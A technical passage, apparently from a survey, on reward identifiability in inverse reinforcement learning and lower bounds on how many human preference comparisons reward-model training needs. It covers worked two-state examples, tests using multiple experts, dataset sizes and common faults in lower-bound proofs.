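where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over next states s′. Each choice of v gives a reward that explains the expert, and there are no others. With an optimal expert, the learner could also choose a penalty for each untaken action. Here the term with log π determines those penalties.

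The terms with v, called shaping terms, add reward early when the agent reaches a good state and subtract it later. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy has only 30 independent probabilities, so 10 numbers remain free. Skalse and colleagues compare several kinds of expert and find that an optimal one leaves more of the reward undetermined than a noisy one.

A small example has two states, X and Y, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "switch" moves it to the other state. The true reward is 1 per step in X and 0 in Y, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5. From either state, the expert then chooses the action that leads to X with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%.

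If v(X) = −2 and v(Y) = 0, adding the shaping terms to the true reward gives a new reward of 1 for pressing "switch" in Y, −1 for pressing it in X, and 0 for pressing "stay". This new reward leads to exactly the same policy as the true reward, so no number of demonstrations can rule it out.

Suppose someone then swaps the buttons' wiring. An agent with the true reward adapts and still heads for X 62% of the time. An agent with the shaped reward heads for Y 82% of the time, because pressing "switch" in Y now gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in Y. The shaped reward would have transferred correctly if the learner had attached it to arriving in X instead of to the button. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier result that shaping transitions in this way preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

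Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, settle the ambiguity by convention. They choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. Their lower bound instead fixes the shaping function in advance, so the learner only has to estimate (1/β)·log π. Suppose D numbers describe a state, there are A actions, and m measures how smoothly the expert's preferences vary with the state. For a single trajectory of T steps, the squared error is then at least of order

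(A/(β²T))^(2m/(2m+D)),

once T is large enough. With m = 1 and D = 8, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, whereas it takes only twice as much in a linear model with a fixed number of features. Even this steep cost covers only learning the policy, because fixing the shaping function removes the ambiguity from the problem.

### Adding a second environment

A second expert with the same reward but a different environment or discount factor can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the second expert in the two-state example has γ = 0.9. It heads for X with probability σ(0.9), or 71%, under the true reward and σ(0.1), or 52.5%, under the shaped reward. Telling the two rewards apart with 95% confidence takes at least 37 of the second expert's choices, by the data-processing argument used earlier.

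*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. For each action a, let P_a and P′_a be its transition matrices in the two environments, whose discount factors are γ and γ′. Placing I − γP_a and I − γ′P′_a side by side, and stacking these blocks for all the actions, gives a matrix with 2S columns, where S is the number of states. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2S − 1. The rank can't reach 2S because adding a constant to every reward never changes either policy.

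In the two-state example, the matrix is

[0.5 0 0.1 0; 0 0.5 0 0.1; 1 −0.5 1 −0.9; −0.5 1 −0.9 1].

The matrix has rank 3, as required. If both experts had γ = 0.5, its rank would be 2 and the shaped reward would remain possible. When only the discount factors differ, the test reduces to checking that the stacked differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others have rank S − 1.

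The test is yes-or-no, but the number of samples needed depends on how close the matrix is to failing it. If the second discount factor is 0.5 + e, the log-odds under the two rewards differ by 2e. The divergence per choice is about 0.47e² for small e, so the learner needs at least about 5.6/e² choices, or about 56,000 for e = 0.01.

Errors in the estimated transitions matter for the same reason. Rolland and colleagues prove that a test on estimated matrices is reliable if the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε·√(2A)·max(γ, γ′), where ε bounds the error of each matrix in spectral norm. In the example, this guarantee holds for ε up to about 0.18 when γ = 0.5 and γ′ = 0.9, but only up to about 0.009 when γ′ = 0.51.

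Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts we observe. If the agent can't influence the weather, a bonus for sunny days never affects its decisions, so demonstrations can't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. The missing information may be harmless, though. In their simulations of a grid with wind, four experts in different winds were enough to find an optimal policy for new wind distributions, although the reward remained unidentifiable. The learned reward could still fail in an environment where the agent controls the wind.

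Restricting the reward to known features can also help. In a simulated investment problem with 400 states, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward up to a constant, because productivity changed independently of the firm's decisions. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to three features, such as sales and investment, the matrix had its full rank of 803. The two policies then determined the reward exactly, because no combination of the features was constant.

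In the two-state example, requiring the reward to depend only on the state excludes the shaped reward, so even one expert is enough. This works only if the expert's true reward meets that requirement. If the expert enjoys pressing a button, the learner will attribute that enjoyment to the state the button leads to.

### When the kind of irrationality is unknown

So far, the learner has known how the expert turns rewards into actions. If β is unknown, the learner can infer only the product βθ from the policy. This does little harm if β is positive and the same for all decisions, because rescaling the reward doesn't change which policy is best. But suppose an expert picks the better option 73% of the time in both medical and financial decisions. If β is 1 for medical decisions and 10 for financial ones, the difference in reward between the two options is 1 in the medical case and only 0.1 in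 the financial case. The learner needs to know this to find a policy that trades health against money correctly. If β can be negative, the learner can't even rule out the opposite reward, because the expert might tend to choose what it likes least.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) allows any rule for turning a reward into a policy. Every reward then fits every policy, because the rule could ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. Any two rewards can therefore generate identical data, so more demonstrations don't help.

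Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, doesn't rule out absurd ones. Given any explanation, a short additional program can compute the expert's policy and then output a description of the expert as perfectly rational, with a reward for doing exactly what it does. Another can output a description of the expert as perfectly anti-rational, with the opposite reward. Both descriptions are at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is probably longer, because it must separate a person's biases from their goals. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

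*Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a reply, disputes the informal step. A person's goals and way of planning might be the shortest description of their behaviour, much as physical laws and initial conditions can be the shortest description of physical events. The fixed number of bits could then matter a great deal, because if each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an advantage of 50 bits gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to one. The theorem doesn't exclude such an advantage, but nobody can compute the shortest programs to check whether it exists.

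Another response is to accept one assumption and learn the expert's biases from data. Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to imitate the expert's planning. They either used tasks with known rewards or assumed that the expert was close to optimal. In simulations, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

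Known rewards are especially useful in the Boltzmann model. About 500 choices between two options whose rewards are known to differ by 1 are enough to estimate a β near 1 with a standard error of 0.1. To use that estimate where the rewards are unknown, the learner must assume that the expert is equally careful there.

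## Using a bound, and checking one

Most published lower bounds give only a rate, but someone about to pay for comparisons wants a specific number. A reviewer of the proof has to check its conditions, because a real dataset may not meet them even when the rate is correct.

### Planning how many comparisons to collect

Suppose developers keep a language model's 4,096 features fixed and fit one unrestricted weight to each. They first have to choose a target and its norm. They want a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the reward differences between responses like those the judges compare. The data norm measures this error.

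By the lower bound, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to d/ε². With the constant 0.296 from Assouad's lemma, every method needs at least about 121,000 comparisons in the worst case. Maximum likelihood needs about 4d/0.01, or 1.6 million (400 per feature), if the comparisons are balanced, meaning that judges split almost evenly on each pair.

A narrower target can require far fewer comparisons. If the developers care about only one reward difference, with feature difference z, the standard error of its estimate is about 2√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z/n). For example, suppose they want to know how much judges value cited sources, and this feature differs by 1 in 1% of the comparisons, independently of the other features. A standard error of 0.1 then takes 40,000 comparisons. Raising the share to 10% reduces this to 4,000. Σ depends on the pairs, not the judges' answers, so developers can find poorly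 covered directions and add pairs that cover them before paying any judge.

The constant should come from a pilot study. In general, the factor of 4 is replaced by 1 divided by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a judge prefers the first response. This assumes that close calls are equally common in all directions. Two judges who answer the same question independently disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so giving some pairs to two judges provides an estimate of the average. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the factor is 6.7 and the budget rises to 2.7 million.

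Judges also differ in how careful they are. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward difference by a consistency score that depends on known facts about the judge. Suppose half the judges answer at random. For close calls, the factor of 4 becomes 8 if the developers know which half to ignore, and 16 if they pool all the answers and correct only for the average consistency.

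Liu, Lu and Sun also derive confidence intervals for the learned rewards, whose width shrinks as 1/√n. If the pilot's intervals are five times too wide, the full study needs about 25 times as many comparisons as the pilot. The theory assumes far more comparisons than features. With fewer than about 2d comparisons, or 8,200 here, some θ will usually fit even random labels perfectly, and the pilot gives no useful estimate of the constant.

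After the pilot, developers can choose pairs adaptively. Standard designs favour pairs with wide confidence intervals. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that this is wasteful if the aim is only to rank each pair correctly. An interval from 0.2 to 2.2 already shows which response is better, while a narrower one from −0.3 to 0.5 does not. The paper's greedy rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. This rule can use many comparisons on near-ties, where a mistake causes little loss, so developers who care about policy loss should stop once the possible loss is small enough.

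### How large current datasets are

Most public collections of human judgements about text contain far fewer than 1.6 million comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, including 40,000 from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained a reward model on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which came with human critiques.

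Websites where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers have collected more. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from about three months of votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French government's site had gathered over 250,000 votes by February 2026. Image datasets can be larger. *PosterReward* (2026) reports 1.17 million comparisons in the HPDv3 dataset.

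The table applies the formula 4d/n to each collection, as if it consisted of balanced comparisons and the reward had 4,096 unrestricted weights.

| Data | Comparisons | Predicted root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40,000 | 0.64 |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | 0.52 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 | 0.45 |
| LMArena | 140,000 | 0.34 |
| French government site | 250,000 | 0.26 |
| HPDv3 (images) | 1,170,000 | 0.12 |

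Whether a dataset is large enough depends on the model developers fit to it. The French site also uses its votes to rank chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model. If the site gave each of the 104 available chatbots one score, the error with 250,000 balanced votes would be only about 0.04.

Much larger collections exist, but people didn't label most of the pairs one by one. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them, using language models for most of the checking. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best previous open reward model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model.

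The formula 4d/n covers only random error in answers that follow the assumed model. If an AI annotator consistently prefers longer responses, collecting more of its labels makes the learner more certain of the wrong reward. In one round of the Skywork experiments, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, whereas simple curation by language models raised it by 0.1. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on 15 million preference pairs from public forums and found no scaling trend on subjective evaluations. Neither project measured error in the reward itself, so these results don't test the 1/n rate, but they show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of useful information.

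### Why reward models can work with less

One reason is that features often vary together, so the data have a low effective dimension. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the covariance, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the ridge effective dimension

d_eff(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)

to replace d in an upper bound. A direction whose variance is much larger than λ counts as almost one dimension, and a direction with much less variance counts as almost none.

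Prior knowledge determines which λ is relevant. Suppose the developers already know each weight to within a standard deviation of τ. For balanced comparisons, the expected squared error is then approximately

4·d_eff(4/(nτ²))/n.

For example, if the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and τ = 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 94,000 comparisons instead of 1.6 million, because the 4,096 features have an effective dimension of only 234.

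This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order d/n. At that sample size, the hard instances require weights of about 18 in the least variable direction, while the prior makes weights much above 1 unlikely. The learner can leave the weights in such directions close to its initial guess with little effect on the comparisons. The guess can still cause harm if the policy later finds responses that differ greatly in those directions, which is the coverage problem again.

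If only a few of the chosen features matter, this sparsity can also reduce the amount of data needed. Pre-training helps too, because it supplies features that already distinguish good responses from bad ones. A model without pre-training would need more data to learn those features from comparisons.

Reward models are also usually tested on how often they agree with human choices, which is an easier target than estimating reward differences accurately. With 40,000 comparisons and a typical error of 0.64, a model would still correctly rank two responses whose rewards differ by 1 about 94% of the time. Judges pick the better response in such a pair only 73% of the time, so the model would agree with a single human answer about 70% of the time. That is close to the 73% that a perfect model would score, even though the model's estimates of reward differences would be poor.

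### Checking a proof

These are common faults in lower-bound proofs and in descriptions of them.

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard instances outside the class | The proof doesn't check the linear constraint or the norm limit | Write out one instance with three or four coordinates |
| Separation in one norm, conclusion in another | A Euclidean distance becomes a data norm with no eigenvalue to convert it | Compute both distances for two instances |
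| Missing sample-size condition | The summary gives a rate but no minimum n | Put the real d, n and norm limit into the theorem |
| Trajectories counted as samples | n changes meaning, or a factor of H disappears | Write the unit beside every n |
| A bound for one algorithm read as a bound for all | The proof relies on a property of a particular estimator | Check whether the proof allows an arbitrary estimator |
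| A constant too small to be useful | The theorem states only an order | Calculate the bound for a realistic problem |

Confusing the norms can change the result a lot. In the earlier three-item example, one eigenvalue of Σ was about 0.15. Two parameters 0.1 apart in that direction are only 0.038 apart in the data norm. A proof that used 0.1 for both distances would give a lower bound on squared error about seven times too large.

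A trivial estimator can reveal a missing sample-size condition. If no reward difference exceeds 2, an estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of at most 4 in the data norm. But with d = 4,096, the lower bound 0.296d/n exceeds 4 whenever n is below about 300. The bound is therefore false for such small samples, and a correct theorem must exclude them.

The condition can also exclude a paper's own experiment. The abstract by Yao and colleagues gives the sparse lower bound as a rate, but the theorem also requires a minimum n that depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ. Their language-model experiment used 3,200 comparisons and 2,048 features, of which the fitted model kept about 154. If the norm limits and the noise level are all 1, as in the paper's numerical examples, and Σ has full rank, the theorem requires at least 5,000 comparisons. That figure uses the printed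 value of 1.99 for the constant ζ, but the paper's formula gives 0.32, which raises the minimum to about 31,000. Under these assumptions, the lower bound doesn't apply to the experiment, though the method may still work well on this data.

A bound's assumptions about how data is collected matter as much as its assumptions about the algorithm. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states a lower bound for every algorithm that receives uniformly random pairs. For K responses, one term is of order K²·log K, and the paper notes that choosing the pairs can reduce it to K·log K. The K²·log K term counts the random comparisons needed to see every possible pair, which is about 9,400 on average for 50 responses. A learner can often find a nearly optimal response without seeing every pair, so the argument needs care even when the pairs are random.

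A minimum sample size is also different from the rate at which error falls. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* points out that earlier worst-case proofs show only how many samples a learner needs before it is likely to see a rare, good response at all. The paper's own bound adds how quickly the error falls after that. Neither kind of result limits a learner that can start from a better model.

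### When the data are sufficient but computation isn't

Information-theoretic lower bounds place no limit on the learner's computing power, so a problem can need very little data and still be impossible to solve in practice.

A construction from public-key cryptography gives an extreme example. A teacher's reward depends on one secret bit, and a student watches the teacher play a game in which each round has three steps:

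1. The teacher sends two random strings in encrypted form.
2. The environment decrypts them and tosses a hidden coin. It then sends two yes-or-no questions, one about each string. On heads, the two correct answers differ. On tails, both are the opposite of the secret bit.
3. The teacher reveals one string, choosing the one whose answer matches the secret bit if there is one.

The student can work out the answer for the revealed string. This answer equals the secret bit if the coin landed heads and the opposite bit if it landed tails, but the student doesn't know how the coin landed. A student with unlimited computing power could decrypt the other string, compare the two answers and learn the secret bit after one round. If the encryption is secure, no efficient student does noticeably better than guessing, even after watching many rounds.

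More demonstrations would not solve this problem, just as more computing power would not help when two rewards generate identical data. For a method that maximises likelihood, developers can tell a failed search from a shortage of data by simulating answers from a known θ. If the method returns a parameter with a lower likelihood than θ, the search has failed. If the parameter has a higher likelihood but is far from θ, the data are insufficient or θ is not identifiable.

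Sometimes an efficient method nearly removes the computational obstacle. For example, the penalised method that Yao and colleagues tested can choose 92 features out of 2,048 without searching all of the about 10¹⁶¹ possible sets.

### Do worst cases matter?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much the cryptographic example shows. Critics say that it is unlike anything a learner will meet. The game includes an adversary that penalises the teacher for any predictable choice, which prevents the teacher from signalling the secret bit directly. The critics find it unsurprising that an environment designed to defeat a learner can do so. They add that practical solvers often succeed on problems that are intractable in the worst case.

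Defenders want guarantees that hold in rich environments, including ones that contain other capable agents. They argue that if adversarial environments are irrelevant, someone should be able to define a natural, realistic class that excludes them. The first counterexample is usually extreme because failures are easiest to prove in extreme cases, so milder failures could be common. They also note that secure cryptography requires problems that are hard on randomly drawn instances, not only on rare ones.

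The defenders are right that an impossibility result can show which assumption to change. In this case, the obstacle disappears if the student and teacher can swap control and the environment's responses don't depend on which of them is acting. But the critics' main objection stands, because the construction gives no estimate of how often a real learner would face a similar situation.

Most of the information-theoretic bounds for reward learning involve no adversary. Proofs that use Assouad's lemma average over random signs, so the difficulty isn't confined to one unlucky reward. But each bound is proved on a specific family of problems. Komanduru and Honorio use nearly uniform transitions, Metelli and colleagues hide one slightly different action among many, and Zhu and colleagues rely on an action that judges rarely compare. These results rule out a better guarantee for the whole class,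 but applying one to a particular robot or chatbot requires evidence that its learning problem has a similar structure.

A local bound, such as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's for noisy experts, is a better answer to the critics because it also applies near ordinary rewards.

An instance-dependent bound goes further by giving a minimum for the actual problem. Zhao and Jun consider learners that must rank every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true reward. On the actual instance, such a learner has to collect enough evidence to rule out every nearby reward that would reverse at least one pair. The expected number of comparisons is therefore at least

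T·log(1/(2.4δ)),

where T is the inverse of the KL divergence per comparison from the hardest such alternative, under the best possible choice of pairs.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives a lower bound of 3,600 comparisons. If the learner divides its comparisons equally among the pairs, the same argument gives a lower bound of 170,000, because only one comparison in a hundred involves the pair with the smaller difference.

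The bound doesn't cover a method that works well only on the rewards it was designed for, so a developer with reliable prior knowledge could need fewer comparisons. Zhao and Jun also prove an upper bound whose leading term matches the lower bound up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest reward difference. That factor is at most a constant times 19 when the largest difference is 5, and at most a constant times 2,750 when it is 10.

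The other terms in the upper bound can be much larger. In the example with 100 pairs, the initial phase of Zhao and Jun's first algorithm alone requires about 236 million comparisons, mostly because its confidence bound uses very conservative constants. The greedy rule avoids this phase. For problems of this form, Zhao and Jun prove that it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the smallest reward difference.
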